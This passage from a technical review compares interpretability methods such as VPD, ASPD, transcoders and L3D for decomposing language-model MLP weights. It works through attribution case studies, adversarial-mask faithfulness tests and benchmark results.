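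Among the 96 active pieces that remained, Christensen and Riggs Smith looked for those active for only one of the two athletes. In the first layer's MLP, they found two for Bryant, one at each part of his name, and one for Woods. Suppressing these directions in the original weights made the model much less likely to name the right sport. This is direct evidence of what the pieces do, but it doesn't show which pieces of the other matrix they work with. Two sentences also contain too few positions to tell mechanisms apart by which pieces are active together.

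*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* addresses the grouping problem that SPD left open. It calculates how strongly the importances of each pair of subcomponents correlate, builds a network with links weighted by these correlations, and divides the network into clusters. On synthetic models with known circuits, this recovered the correct structure. In small language models, it found clusters spanning several layers, and the texts that activate them most suggest consistent functions, such as tracking an important person or thing, or marking tense. The abstract presents these clusters as hypotheses for causal tests, which is reasonable for groups based on activity alone.

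Correlation avoids the low threshold and the choice of α, but has the same problem with shared output halves. Suppose an output-side piece is active at 10% of positions, and an input-side piece at 1% of those and nowhere else. If their importances are all 0 or 1, the correlation is only about 0.09, although the input-side piece is never active without the output-side piece. If the output-side piece were active everywhere with an importance of 1, it would have no correlation with anything, because its importance would never vary.

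A one-directional measure would handle this case better. The output-side piece is active 100% of the time that the input-side piece is. But so is every other piece that is active everywhere, including those with no connection to this input-side piece. To tell connected pieces from unconnected ones, a method also has to use the weights or test how removing one piece affects the other.

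## Tracing and measuring the links in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trace links through the weights to explain particular predictions, one short text at a time. In their smallest graphs, the links across an MLP look simple, often with one piece of W_in feeding one piece of W_out. But part of that simplicity comes from how they cut the graphs down.

### The model and its pieces

The model is a standard transformer with four layers, numbered 0 to 3, trained on a large text collection called the Pile. Of its 67 million parameters, about 39 million belong to the embedding table, which assigns a vector to each token in the vocabulary. VPD decomposes only the other 28 million, which make up four attention matrices and two MLP matrices in each layer.

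VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 were live, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. On average, the model needs 205 of these, or about 2%, at each position in a text.

| Layer | Live pieces | Pieces needed at an average position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 |

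Each piece has a name such as up:327 or down:3473, where "up" stands for W_in and "down" for W_out. The numbers are arbitrary, so an up piece and a down piece with the same number have no special connection.

To find out what a piece responds to, Bushnaq and colleagues look at texts in which it has high importance. They also had a large language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, label each piece in about eight words, based on up to 30 such examples. These labels are only a rough guide, and in the case studies the researchers found some that missed part of what a piece does.

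### Measuring a link on one text

A piece's activation is the dot product of its read vector with whatever reaches its matrix. For an input-side piece this is v_i·x, and for an output-side piece it is the dot product of q_j with the neurons' activations. The attribution from a source piece to a target piece is the product of three numbers:

- how fast the target's activation changes as the source's activation changes
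- the source's activation
- the source's causal importance

The attribution is 0.6 if the rate of change is 0.3, the source's activation is 2 and its importance is 1. If the importance is 0.5 instead, the attribution falls to 0.3.

An ordinary gradient would mix direct and indirect effects. A subcomponent in layer 0 can affect one in layer 3 directly, because the residual stream carries its output past the layers in between, or indirectly, by changing the activations of subcomponents in layers 1 and 2. Bushnaq and colleagues stop the gradient at every subcomponent other than the source and the target, so that it measures only the direct effect.

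Within one MLP, no other subcomponent lies between the two sides, so stopping the gradient changes nothing. The attribution from input-side piece i to output-side piece j is then

g_i (v_i·x)(q_jᵀ D′(x) u_i)

where g_i is the importance of piece i, and D′(x) is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of the nonlinearity at each neuron. Apart from g_i, this is the coupling formula's term for the pair, with slopes in place of gates. With GELU the two differ, and like any gradient, the attribution can miss the effect of a piece that works by closing gates.

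Like a coupling, an attribution depends on scaling, in this case the scaling of the target's vectors. Attributions can therefore be compared fairly only between sources of the same target. The case studies mostly do this, because they trace back from the predicted token to the largest source at each step.

Bushnaq and colleagues also define a dataset-wide version. It sums a pair's attributions over all positions, then divides by the source's total importance and by the typical size of the target's activation, which removes the scaling problem. This version could produce a table of average links between the two sides of every MLP. Their case studies use the single-text version, and Goodfire describes the resulting graphs as "a rough approximation of how strongly the subcomponents interact".

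### Cutting a graph down to one prediction

Even a short text uses too many pieces to study by hand. Only three tokens can influence the prediction that follows "The princess lost", but at the average number of pieces per token, they would use about 600 in total. Many of those have purposes other than making this prediction, such as predicting what follows "The".

To find the pieces that matter for one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the pieces fixed and search for new importances. They lower the importances as far as they can while keeping the probability of the chosen token high. A piece stays in the graph if its new importance is above zero.

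The search has two versions. The strict version tests each set of importances with random masks and with masks that an optimizer has chosen to do the most damage, as in VPD's training. The lenient version multiplies each piece by its importance and runs the model once, so every piece outside the graph is removed entirely. It produces much smaller graphs, and these are the graphs in which clear pairs stand out.

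### Two pairs behind a pronoun

In the text "The princess lost her crown.", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The lenient search finds a graph of six pieces, which form two separate paths. Each path crosses one MLP through one input-side piece and one output-side piece.

The first path begins at "princess", where up:327 in layer 0 reads the token's embedding directly and feeds down:3473. Attention in layer 3 moves the result to the position of "lost", using one piece of its value matrix and one of its output matrix. This raises the probability of "her". When Bushnaq and colleagues removed that output piece from the full model, the most likely next word changed to "his", so the path seems to carry the information that the person is female. The attention step isn't specific to gender, since the query and key pieces it uses are active at almost every token.

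The second path stays at "lost", where up:401 in layer 2 feeds down:773, which raises the probability of "her" directly. The up:401 piece responds mainly to verbs and takes context into account. In "I'd like to do something like this", it has an importance of 1 on "do" and the first "like", but 0 on the second "like", which isn't a verb. The down:773 piece is needed when an object pronoun is likely to come next, among other situations.

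Of these four pieces, down:3473 is the hardest to interpret. It is active on female names and in passages about women, but also in unrelated contexts, some apparently scientific. It could be another shared output half, or a single piece with two unrelated functions depending on the sign of its activation. Either way, up:327 is its strongest source in this sentence, but other pieces may be its strongest sources elsewhere, so the name "the princess mechanism" would fit up:327 at most, not the pair.

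A different pair appears in a second sentence, "The prince lost his crown." The model gives "his" a probability of 0.512, and the lenient search again finds six pieces in two paths, but the layer 0 pair at "prince" is up:2822 and down:3455. These pieces, and the attention pieces they feed, are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess sentence with only the six pieces from the prince graph, the model predicted "his". They take this as a sign that the model predicts a male pronoun by default.

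In the small prince graph, the verb path also runs through a different pair, up:3063 and down:1189 in layer 0 instead of up:401 and down:773 in layer 2. The larger graphs from the strict search contain the verb path for both sentences, with the layer 0 pieces feeding up:401, so each small graph kept a different part of the same longer path. The lenient search keeps only enough pieces to make the right word likely, so a pair missing from a small graph may still be in use.

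### Two input pieces for one closing bracket

The other case study uses a fragment of mathematical text consisting of an opening angle bracket, u, a comma and v. The model correctly predicts a closing angle bracket, with a probability of 0.547. The lenient search finds 14 pieces. In layer 3, up:2565 and up:1051 both feed down:1414, so the link across the MLP isn't one-to-one here. The largest direct source of the prediction is down:1414. On the input side, up:1051 responds to a wider range of closing delimiters than up:2565 does.

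| Prediction | Layer | Input-side pieces | Output-side piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her" | 0, at "princess" | up:327, which reads the embedding of "princess" | down:3473, active on female names, text about women and unrelated contexts |
| "her" | 2, at "lost" | up:401, active mainly on verbs | down:773, needed before object pronouns and in other situations |
| Closing angle bracket | 3, at "v" | up:2565, and up:1051 for closing delimiters more generally | down:1414, which favors the angle bracket over other delimiters |

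The second-largest source of the prediction is down:1560 in layer 2, which receives its input from up:2151 in the same layer. It raises the probability of the closing bracket directly and also feeds both input-side pieces in layer 3, so the two MLPs work partly in series.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the two output-side subcomponents by removing them from the full model. The probability of the bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.158 without down:1414, to 0.243 without down:1560, and to 0.046 without either. The model then favored other delimiters, such as a closing parenthesis, so it still predicted a closing delimiter but could no longer identify the right kind.

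These numbers also roughly indicate how much the two pieces depend on each other. Removing down:1414 divides the odds of the bracket by about 6.4, and removing down:1560 divides them by about 3.8. Removing both divides the odds by 25, close to the 24 or so expected if the two effects were independent. If down:1560 worked mainly through down:1414, removing both would have had little more effect than removing down:1414 alone. Most of down:1560's effect must therefore be direct or follow some route that avoids down:1414.

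The attributions can't show how up:2565 and up:1051 combine. Suppose two inputs, each equal to 1, feed a ReLU neuron. If the neuron computes ReLU(x_1 + x_2), removing one input lowers its output from 2 to 1. If it computes the logical AND, ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), removing one input lowers its output from 1 to 0. In both cases each input has a slope of 1 and an activation of 1, so the attributions are identical. For the bracket, down:1414 might need both input-side pieces, or either one might be enough. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that an attribution graph records how strongly one piece influences another but can't be used to calculate the model's output.

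The most direct test of a link to down:1414 would be to remove one input-side piece and measure how far the activation of down:1414 falls. The two case studies report ablations of only output-side pieces and attention pieces, so the evidence for the links across the MLPs comes from gradients and the searches.

### Why six pieces are not the whole mechanism

The six-piece graph for "her" seems to pass its test. With all other pieces removed, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 originally. With random masks on the other pieces, the probability is 0.969. For "The lady lost", the same six pieces also give 0.895 with everything else removed, but random masks lower this to 0.275.

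However, when an optimizer chose the masks, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 after only four steps. The strict search, which guards against such masks, kept 150 pieces for the same prediction.

| Graph | Other pieces removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her", 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her", 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his", 160 pieces | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

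Searching with random masks alone doesn't solve the problem. The 14-piece graph it found for "her" also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

The small graph does better than the full model because it leaves out the pieces that make other words more likely after "lost". It also leaves out the pieces that suppress those words in the full model, and two paths that favor "her" are then enough. An adversary can restore the pieces that favor other words without restoring those that suppress them, and the six pieces in the graph can't make up for that. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six pieces are sufficient for the prediction but are far from a full account of how the model makes it.

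Part of the collapse may come from the severity of the test. With only one text, the adversary's masks don't have to work across many texts, so they could exploit accidental noise. The researchers limit this by using adversarial masks only for pieces that already had some importance on the text, and random masks for the rest. A probability below 0.0005 still doesn't show that each of the other 144 pieces is essential. 150 may not be the right number either, since the probability falls to 0.443 even for that graph.

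A simpler experiment on the bracket text supports the warning without using an adversary to judge the full model. When Bushnaq and colleagues took their 158-piece graph's layer 1 attention output pieces out of the full model, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they took the same pieces out of the graph and ran it with everything outside it removed, the probability stayed at about 1.000. The lenient test therefore failed to show how much the full model depends on these pieces. In the announcement of VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues say that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding small subnetworks, because those methods rarely use an adversary.

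Under the lenient test, the clean one-to-one relationship in a pair such as up:327 and down:3473 is partly a result of removing everything else. In the six-piece graph, these are the only two pieces left in their MLP at "princess". No other input-side piece can change the gates, so the pair works much like a transcoder latent. In the full model, other pieces write to the same neurons.

The link is probably real, because the pieces in the small graph correspond almost exactly to the most strongly attributed ones in the main paths of the 150-piece graph, so the two searches give the same strongest links. The evidence doesn't show that such a pair is a complete mechanism, or that neither piece has other important partners. The remaining pieces may include some that help up:327 drive down:3473, some that keep the neurons in the right range, and some that only suppress other words. A list of 150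 pieces doesn't separate these roles, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain the complete graph.

### How much input-side pieces share neurons

Whether other pieces disturb a pair depends on how often they write to the same neurons at the same time. Bushnaq and colleagues measure this roughly for every two pieces of W_in in the same layer. They multiply an overlap in weights by an overlap in activation:

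I(c, c′) = [Σ |u_c| |u_c′| / Σ u_c²] × [Σ |s_c| |s_c′| / Σ s_c²]

The first two sums run over the neurons and the other two over all positions in a set of texts. Here s_c is the activation of piece c multiplied by its causal importance. (The formula in the paper appears to use the importance of c for both pieces, but the explanation beside it weights each piece by its own.)

Multiplying the two overlaps gives the same total as multiplying the sizes of the two pieces' contributions to each neuron at each position and adding up the products. Dividing by the denominators expresses this total relative to the total for piece c paired with itself, so I(c, c) is always 1. An entry far below 1 suggests that c′ has little influence on how the neurons respond to c.

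In the three-neuron example, the pieces with u_1 = (1, 1, 0) and u_2 = (0, 1, 1) each use two neurons and share one, so their weight overlap is 0.5. Suppose piece 1 is active with strength 1 at 100 positions, and piece 2 is active with strength 2 at ten of those and nowhere else. The activation overlap for piece 1 is 20/100 = 0.2, which gives I(1, 2) = 0.1. For piece 2, it is 20/40 = 0.5, which gives I(2, 1) = 0.25. The measure is asymmetric by design, because a strong or common piece can matter much more to a weak or rare one than the reverse.

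In layer 0, most entries are much smaller than 1. Quite a few are large, but many of these fall into two patterns. When the pieces are sorted by group, some large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, so pieces in the same group interact. Others form long horizontal and vertical stripes, which come from a few pieces that interact with nearly all the others. Pieces that are almost always active would produce such stripes, because they are present whenever any other piece is.

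Bushnaq and colleagues had hoped to see both patterns, because they argue that unrelated computations in one MLP should interact little. They also suspect that VPD's training favors this outcome, since many pieces that interact strongly could hardly be removed in arbitrary combinations. If the groups do interact little, an analyst could study each one almost separately and then add the effect of the few pieces that are always active.

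However, the plots support this less strongly than they appear to. The algorithm that forms the groups joins pieces active at the same positions, and half of the formula also measures how much pieces are active together. Some blocks would therefore appear even if the pieces in a group shared no more neurons than any others. Small entries between groups are also expected when pieces are rarely active. Two independent pieces that are each active at 1% of positions, always with the same strength, have an activation overlap of only 0.01.

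The weight overlap may distinguish unrelated pieces poorly because its formula ignores signs. If two pieces write to all 3,072 neurons with independent, normally distributed strengths, their dot product is close to zero, but their weight overlap is about 0.64. The overlap falls far below 0.64 only if each piece concentrates on a limited set of neurons. Plotting the two overlaps separately would show whether pieces write to different neurons or are just rarely active together.

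Layer 1 is less encouraging. It has particularly many large entries, which Bushnaq and colleagues see as a possible further sign that something went wrong with the decomposition there. The small number of live pieces may be another sign. Of the layer's 848 live pieces, 386 belong to attention, which leaves 462 for the MLP's two matrices together. Each matrix can have a rank of up to 768, and if their actual ranks are anywhere near that, the live pieces can't add up to them. The rest of each matrix must then lie in pieces that VPD treats as almost never needed. Either the model makes little use of this MLP, or VPD has merged mechanisms that should be separate.

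Most importantly, the matrix compares input-side pieces only with each other. It contains neither q_j nor p_j, so it can't match an input-side piece with a piece of W_out. Two input-side pieces may share many neurons that no important output-side piece reads, in which case their interaction doesn't affect the prediction. They may also write small amounts to neurons whose gates are fully open, where their contributions add and neither piece changes the other's effect.

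The measure can also miss interactions that matter. It leaves out pieces with an importance of zero, but in the real model these still write to the neurons and can change a gate's value. Many small entries could also add up to a considerable effect on one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude and say it doesn't settle whether the interactions are simple enough to understand.

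## Methods that tie reading and writing together from the start

With VPD, researchers look for links between the two sides of an MLP only after training, and both gradients and joint activity can mislead them. Other methods build the link into each unit. Most of these involve a tradeoff, usually dropping the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights.

### A transcoder latent as a gated rank-one map

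A transcoder latent looks quite different from a subcomponent, but Cao and colleagues show that the two have nearly the same form. Without its bias, which they leave out for simplicity, latent k contributes ReLU(e_k·x) d_k to the output. This equals

g_k(x) (e_k·x) d_k

where the gate g_k(x) is 1 if e_k·x is positive and 0 otherwise. The matrix d_k e_kᵀ has rank one and crosses the whole MLP in one step.

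Take e = (1, −1) and d = (2, 0, 1). For x = (3, 1), the dot product is 2, so the gate is open and the latent writes (4, 0, 2). For x = (1, 3), the dot product is −2, so the gate is closed and the latent writes nothing, whereas the matrix alone would write (−4, 0, −2). A bias moves the point at which the gate opens and adds a fixed multiple of d while it is open.

In SPD and VPD, the causal importance acts as a kind of gate, but a separate network predicts it. In a transcoder latent, e_k determines the gate and is also the read direction, so the latent can't gate on one property of the input while reading another. Each latent also has a single write direction, d_k, and writes only positive multiples of it.

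The real layer has a similar form. Each neuron's column of W_out times its row of W_in gives a rank-one map from input to output, and the neuron's gate scales that map. A transcoder replaces these maps with a larger set, of which only a few are active at a time.

This is also why a transcoder's components have no target weights to sum to. The real layer applies W_out W_in, the sum of all its neurons' maps, only to an input that fully opens every gate, so matching that matrix would be a poor test of a transcoder. APD could keep the requirement that components sum to the original weights because its components have separate parts in W_in and W_out and still pass through the real neurons.

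### How many latents are neurons after all

Nothing in a transcoder's training refers to the original neurons, but many latents end up close to one. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They looked for latents whose read and write directions both closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7. (These models have gated MLPs, so the neuron's read direction is the sum or difference of its two input vectors.)

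In the late layers of the Gemma models, such latents make up 6% of the transcoder in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. They are active far more often than other latents, so they account for 58% to 83% of all activations in these layers. They are rare in early layers. A matching latent is typically active about a third as often as its neuron, so it is a more selective version of the neuron.

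Latents that are not neuron-like have a weaker connection to the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the slopes of each transcoder with those of the real MLP and found that the agreement came mainly from the neuron-like latents. They also trained transcoders twice from different random starting points. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 reappeared in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron-like. With a million latents, about 22,000 reappeared and fewer than half were neuron-like, so in very wide transcoders a latent can be reproducible without matching any single neuron.

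In late layers, a transcoder often finds pairings of read and write directions that the layer's own neurons already have. Shabalin and Piotrowski also changed the training so that the remaining latents became combinations of a few neurons, with little loss of accuracy. This would keep the convenience of one read direction and one write direction per latent and restore part of the connection to the weights.

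### How ASPD connects weights to features

ASPD separates the gate from the read direction. It begins like a sparse autoencoder: an encoder turns the residual stream r into a long list of feature activations, mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds r from them. Each feature c also has its own rank-one piece u_c v_cᵀ of the weight matrix W under study. The piece is on wherever the feature is active and off everywhere else. ASPD reconstructs the matrix's output as

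Σ g_c(r) (v_c·x) u_c

where x is the matrix's input and g_c(r) is 1 or 0. Training minimizes the error in this output together with the error in r, with 32 features active at an average position. Because the gate doesn't depend on v_c, a piece can write positive or negative multiples of u_c, which a transcoder latent can't.

Cao and colleagues would have preferred to train each piece to affect, or depend on, only a few features, and to check this during training by measuring the effects of ablations. With 24,576 pieces and as many features, that would involve about 604 million pairs at every training step. They instead give each piece the gate of one feature, which takes less compute. ASPD has no loss that makes the pieces add up to W, and it doesn't test them with partial ablations.

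For both MLP matrices, the gate reads the residual stream at the MLP's input. An output-side piece reads the neurons along v_c, but whether it is on depends on what entered the layer, so it is tied to the layer's input as well as its output. Cao and colleagues chose this because gates that read from inside a module often produced pieces that were active on only a few unrelated tokens. They suspect that the activations inside a module carry too little of the residual stream's information.

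### Tests on one matrix at a time

To compare ASPD with VPD, Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models: W_in in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, W_out in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, and the attention output matrix in layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B. They trained each method on two billion tokens. They also included a transcoder in the rewritten form, trained to imitate the same single matrix.

They ran four tests:

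- **Intruder:** a language model sees four texts that activate one piece and one text that activates another, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing scores 0.20.
- **Overlap:** how far the sets of tokens that activate two pieces coincide, where 0 means not at all.
- **Match:** a language model rates, from 1 to 3, whether a piece has the same meaning as the output feature it affects most. The score is the margin over random pairs.
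- **Edit:** the researchers subtract the pieces that most affect one output feature from the weights. The score is how well the change stays on that feature, relative to subtracting random pieces.

| Test | Matrix | ASPD | Rewritten transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | GPT-2 W_in | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| | Gemma W_out | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| | Qwen attention output | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
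| Overlap | GPT-2 W_in | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | Gemma W_out | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| | Qwen attention output | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Match | GPT-2 W_in | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| | Gemma W_out | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| | Qwen attention output | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Edit | GPT-2 W_in | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| | Gemma W_out | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| | Qwen attention output | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

VPD does badly on the two larger models, even under the fairer rule that a piece counts as active only when its importance exceeds 0.1. This rule raises VPD's intruder score on GPT-2 to 0.53, level with the rewritten transcoder, but the score on Gemma is only 0.22. Adding ASPD's local reconstruction loss to VPD helps a little, giving a score of 0.25 on Gemma. Scores this close to chance may mean VPD's training largely failed on these matrices.

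The edit scores make the edits look better than they are. With ASPD, the intended feature accounted for about 5% of the total change in feature activations on Qwen and about 1% on Gemma. That is a large share for one feature among tens of thousands, but most of the change still falls on other features. There is also no guarantee that W contains the pieces that the researchers subtract from it.

Every method in the table decomposes a single matrix, so none of these results compares a joined unit with a split pair. On Gemma's W_out, the rewritten transcoder takes neuron activations as input, whereas an ordinary transcoder takes the layer's input. The rewritten transcoder's 0.29 is therefore not evidence against ordinary transcoders.

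Another experiment is relevant to whether joining makes subcomponents harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues trained the rewritten transcoder with an extra loss that makes its pieces add up to the matrix, and separately with a version of the random ablation test. On Qwen, the first lowered its intruder score from 0.60 to 0.36, and the second lowered it to 0.22. On GPT-2, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.45 with the first and 0.18 with the second. So at least in this setup, the properties that make subcomponents faithful to the weights also made them harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues still think the ablation test is valuable, and say that adapting it properly to ASPD would take considerable work.

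### One gate for both sides of an MLP

ASPD comes closest to joining the input and output sides in a separate run on all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small. To save compute, Cao and colleagues used one set of gates in each layer for W_in, W_out and the attention output matrix. Input-side piece 2535 and output-side piece 2535 of the same layer therefore share a gate and are always on at the same positions. In VPD, matching numbers don't indicate a link because the numbering is arbitrary.

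A shared gate would change the result on the compressed-computation toy model, where SPD found 100 input-side pieces and one shared W_out. Let h_i be the neurons' activations when only feature i is active. An output-side piece with v_i = h_i / |h_i|² and u_i = W_out h_i exactly reproduces the layer's output for that feature, including its leaks. The other 99 pieces are off, so they don't interfere. ASPD could therefore describe the layer as 100 matched pairs. If the patterns h_i are spread evenly over the 50 neurons, the output-side pieces add up to about twice W_out, whereas SPD requires them to add up to W_out.

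The shared gate only ensures that the two pieces are active at the same positions, though. It doesn't make the input-side piece write to the neurons that the output-side piece with the same number reads. For example, in the layer 7 pair that responds to television networks and to news in general, the input-side piece is number 2535, but its strongest link is to output-side piece 3885. Output-side piece 2535 is active at all the same positions as the input-side piece but ranks lower, presumably because its read direction overlaps less with what the input-side piece writes.

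That ranking comes from ASPD's linking score, which multiplies the fixed product q_j·u_i by the average of v_i·x, counted as zero wherever either piece is off. Because the score leaves out D(x), it can have the wrong sign. Suppose u_i = (1, 1) and q_j = (1, −0.5), so their product is 0.5. If the first neuron's gate is open at only 5% of the positions where both pieces are on, and the second neuron's gate is always open, the average coupling is 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45. The score then indicates that piece i strengthens piece j, although piece i mostly weakens it.

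A similar formula works much better between transcoders. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* scores the link from a latent in one layer to a latent in a later layer by multiplying the first latent's activation by the dot product of its decoder vector and the second latent's encoder vector. Only the residual stream lies between the two latents, so apart from normalization, this product is the first latent's direct contribution to the second. A transcoder keeps each nonlinearity inside a latent, while ASPD and VPD leave it between two subcomponents.

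ASPD's score would be easy to correct. With 32 pieces active in each matrix, each position has only about 1,024 pairs, so one could calculate q_jᵀ D(x) u_i for each pair and then average the results. For the layer 7 pair, Cao and colleagues rely on the uncorrected score and on the texts that activate each piece. They tested their attention links more strictly, by deleting pairs of pieces from the weights and checking that the attention pattern changed.

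### Directions that span all the weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces another approach, local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), which looks for directions in which the weights could change. Each direction can include every weight and bias in the network.

L3D measures the distance between the network's outputs on an input and on a second, randomly chosen input, then calculates the gradient of that distance with respect to the parameters. It trains a set of directions in parameter space, each low-rank in every matrix, so that a few of them are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any input.

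For an MLP, this joins the two sides automatically. Let h be the neurons' activations, and let δ be the gradient of the distance with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to the weights then has two parts:

- in W_out: δ hᵀ
- in W_in: (D′(x) W_outᵀ δ) xᵀ

The gradients of the input and output matrices are both rank-one and come from the same input and the same backpropagated error δ. A direction that reconstructs the gradient must therefore contain an input-side part and an output-side part that belong together. But like other gradient methods, L3D can miss a subcomponent that works by closing gates.

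In the five-feature toy model of superposition, L3D found five directions, each containing the weights that compress and recover one feature. It reconstructed the gradients with 19% error. A better test for MLPs is a network with four hidden layers of ten GELU neurons that learned to square each of five inputs. L3D again found one direction per input, each spanning all the layers. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the matching output.

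L3D's error in that network was 32%, partly because Chrisman and colleagues let it use only a tenth of its directions on average. With five directions, that is half a direction per input. They also tried L3D on two blocks from real models. The error was 40% on an attention block of a small language model and 23% on a convolutional block of an image classifier. They didn't try it on a transformer MLP.

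L3D's directions also don't add up to the network's weights. They describe which small weight changes would affect an output, not which parts of the weights produce it. In the simplest toy model, moving the weights far enough along a direction switched a computation off completely, but Chrisman and colleagues note that this is harder in networks with more complicated loss landscapes.

### Grouping while the pieces are still learning

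A smaller change would be to group VPD's subcomponents during training, which Bushnaq and colleagues suggest but haven't tried. Input-side and output-side subcomponents in the same group would share a mask, and each matrix's subcomponents would still sum to that matrix.

Groups formed early could be hard to correct. If two pieces always share a mask, training never tests the model with one and without the other, so it produces no evidence that they should be separated. A method would probably have to split groups occasionally or give their pieces separate masks in some tests.

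Farnik and colleagues tie the sides more loosely by training their two autoencoders together, on activations instead of weights. Each output latent can still depend on several input latents, and the real MLP still computes the link between them. Their method and transcoders are the only ones here that researchers have both trained and measured on whole MLPs in language models:

| Method | What ties the two sides | Tests on a whole MLP |
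|---|---|---|
| APD | One component has parts in both matrices | Toy models |
| Transcoder | One latent reads the input and writes the output | Language models |
| Jointly trained autoencoders | A penalty leaves few links between input and output latents | Language models |
| ASPD | One gate switches pieces of both matrices | GPT-2 small, examples only |
| L3D | One direction has parts in both matrices | Toy models |
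| VPD with grouping during training | One mask scales pieces of both matrices | None |

### What a narrower decomposition does to shared pieces

More recent work on parameter decomposition has decomposed the two matrices separately. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only what a model needs for a chosen set of inputs. In each matrix, a remainder holds everything else. The remainder stays fully in place on ordinary text, but the model has to work without it on the chosen inputs.

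Their results show that a split decomposition can be useful even when nobody knows which pieces are partners. In a 12-layer model, they found two W_out pieces specific to the Python lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". They swapped the write directions of these two pieces, and did the same for two attention pieces. The edited models completed the first line with "pd" and the second with "np", and their predictions on most other text hardly changed.

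They also describe a risk that training could rotate u_i and q_j together, so that they still fit each other but no longer match the directions the original model uses. Ablation tests should prevent this, because each new piece also has to work with the original weights of the other matrix. But in attention, Vigouroux and Sharkey found that the write directions of query and key pieces varied more between runs than other directions, and they suspect a similar drift in the neuron-side vectors of MLPs. The nonlinearity should limit this drift in MLPs, since rotating a pattern in neuron space changes which gates open.

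Vigouroux and Sharkey's most relevant result for pairing comes from the toy model with a hidden identity matrix, which SPD splits into two pieces that every feature shares. When they chose only inputs with feature 2, they found one piece in each matrix, so each piece had a single partner in the next matrix. The piece of the identity matrix passed feature 2 through unchanged. When they chose inputs with three of the five features, they found both pieces of the identity matrix again. A shared output half can therefore look like a private one if the researcher chooses a narrow enough set of inputs.

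## How split subcomponents and transcoder latents compare in tests

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD's subcomponents with transcoder latents on the four MLPs of their 67-million-parameter model. Most of the results favor VPD, but the researchers were testing their own method on one small model, and some of their measures suit split units better than joined ones.

### Counting units of different sizes

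A good decomposition reproduces the model's behavior with few active units, so a comparison has to count them. One transcoder latent covers an MLP from input to output, while VPD needs at least one piece of W_in and one of W_out. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several MLP outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore used three counts:

- active units per module, meaning latents per layer for a transcoder and pieces per matrix for VPD
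- active units per MLP output, which includes the pieces of both matrices and every cross-layer latent that writes to that output
- the total number of parameters in the active units

The choice of count can change which method looks best. Suppose that at some position VPD needs 10 pieces of each MLP matrix, and each kind of transcoder needs 16 latents per layer:

| Count | VPD | Ordinary transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder |
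|---|---|---|---|
| Per module | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Per MLP output | 20 | 16 | 40 on average |
| Parameters per layer | 76,800 | 24,576 | 43,008 on average |

VPD has the lowest count in the first row, and the ordinary transcoder has the lowest in the other two. A piece stores 3,840 numbers and an ordinary latent stores 1,536, so VPD can have a lower third count than the ordinary transcoder only if it needs fewer than one piece per matrix for every five latents.

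Bushnaq and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder in the usual way, to imitate the output of each MLP. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the model's cross-entropy loss rose. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so an increase of 0.1 means that the probability typically falls by about 10%. For a given number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, whichever of the three counts they used.

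That is a strong result, given how heavily the third count penalizes VPD. But none of the counts includes the links between the two sides, so a shorter list of active pieces is not always a shorter explanation of what the MLP does. Ten active pieces on each side have 100 possible couplings, which depend on the neurons' gates, while sixteen latents have only 16 fixed links between reading and writing.

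The counts also leave out the computation needed to choose the active units. Whether a transcoder latent is active depends only on its own read direction and threshold for a given input, while VPD uses a separate predictor that is larger than the model.

Part of VPD's advantage could come from the split. If two mechanisms are active at the same position and share an output half, VPD counts that half once, whereas a transcoder may need two latents with the same write direction. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens.

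### Training every method on the final output

The first comparison was also uneven because VPD trains on the model's final output, which is close to what the loss measures, while the transcoders had trained only on the outputs of single MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the final output, using the same KL divergence as VPD.

This requires a decision about what each replacement layer should read. They tried three settings:

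- **Clean inputs:** they replace all four MLPs, but each replacement reads the residual stream as the original model would have computed it.
- **Inputs with errors:** they replace all four, and each replacement reads a stream that contains the errors of the earlier ones.
- **One layer:** they replace a single MLP and leave the others alone.

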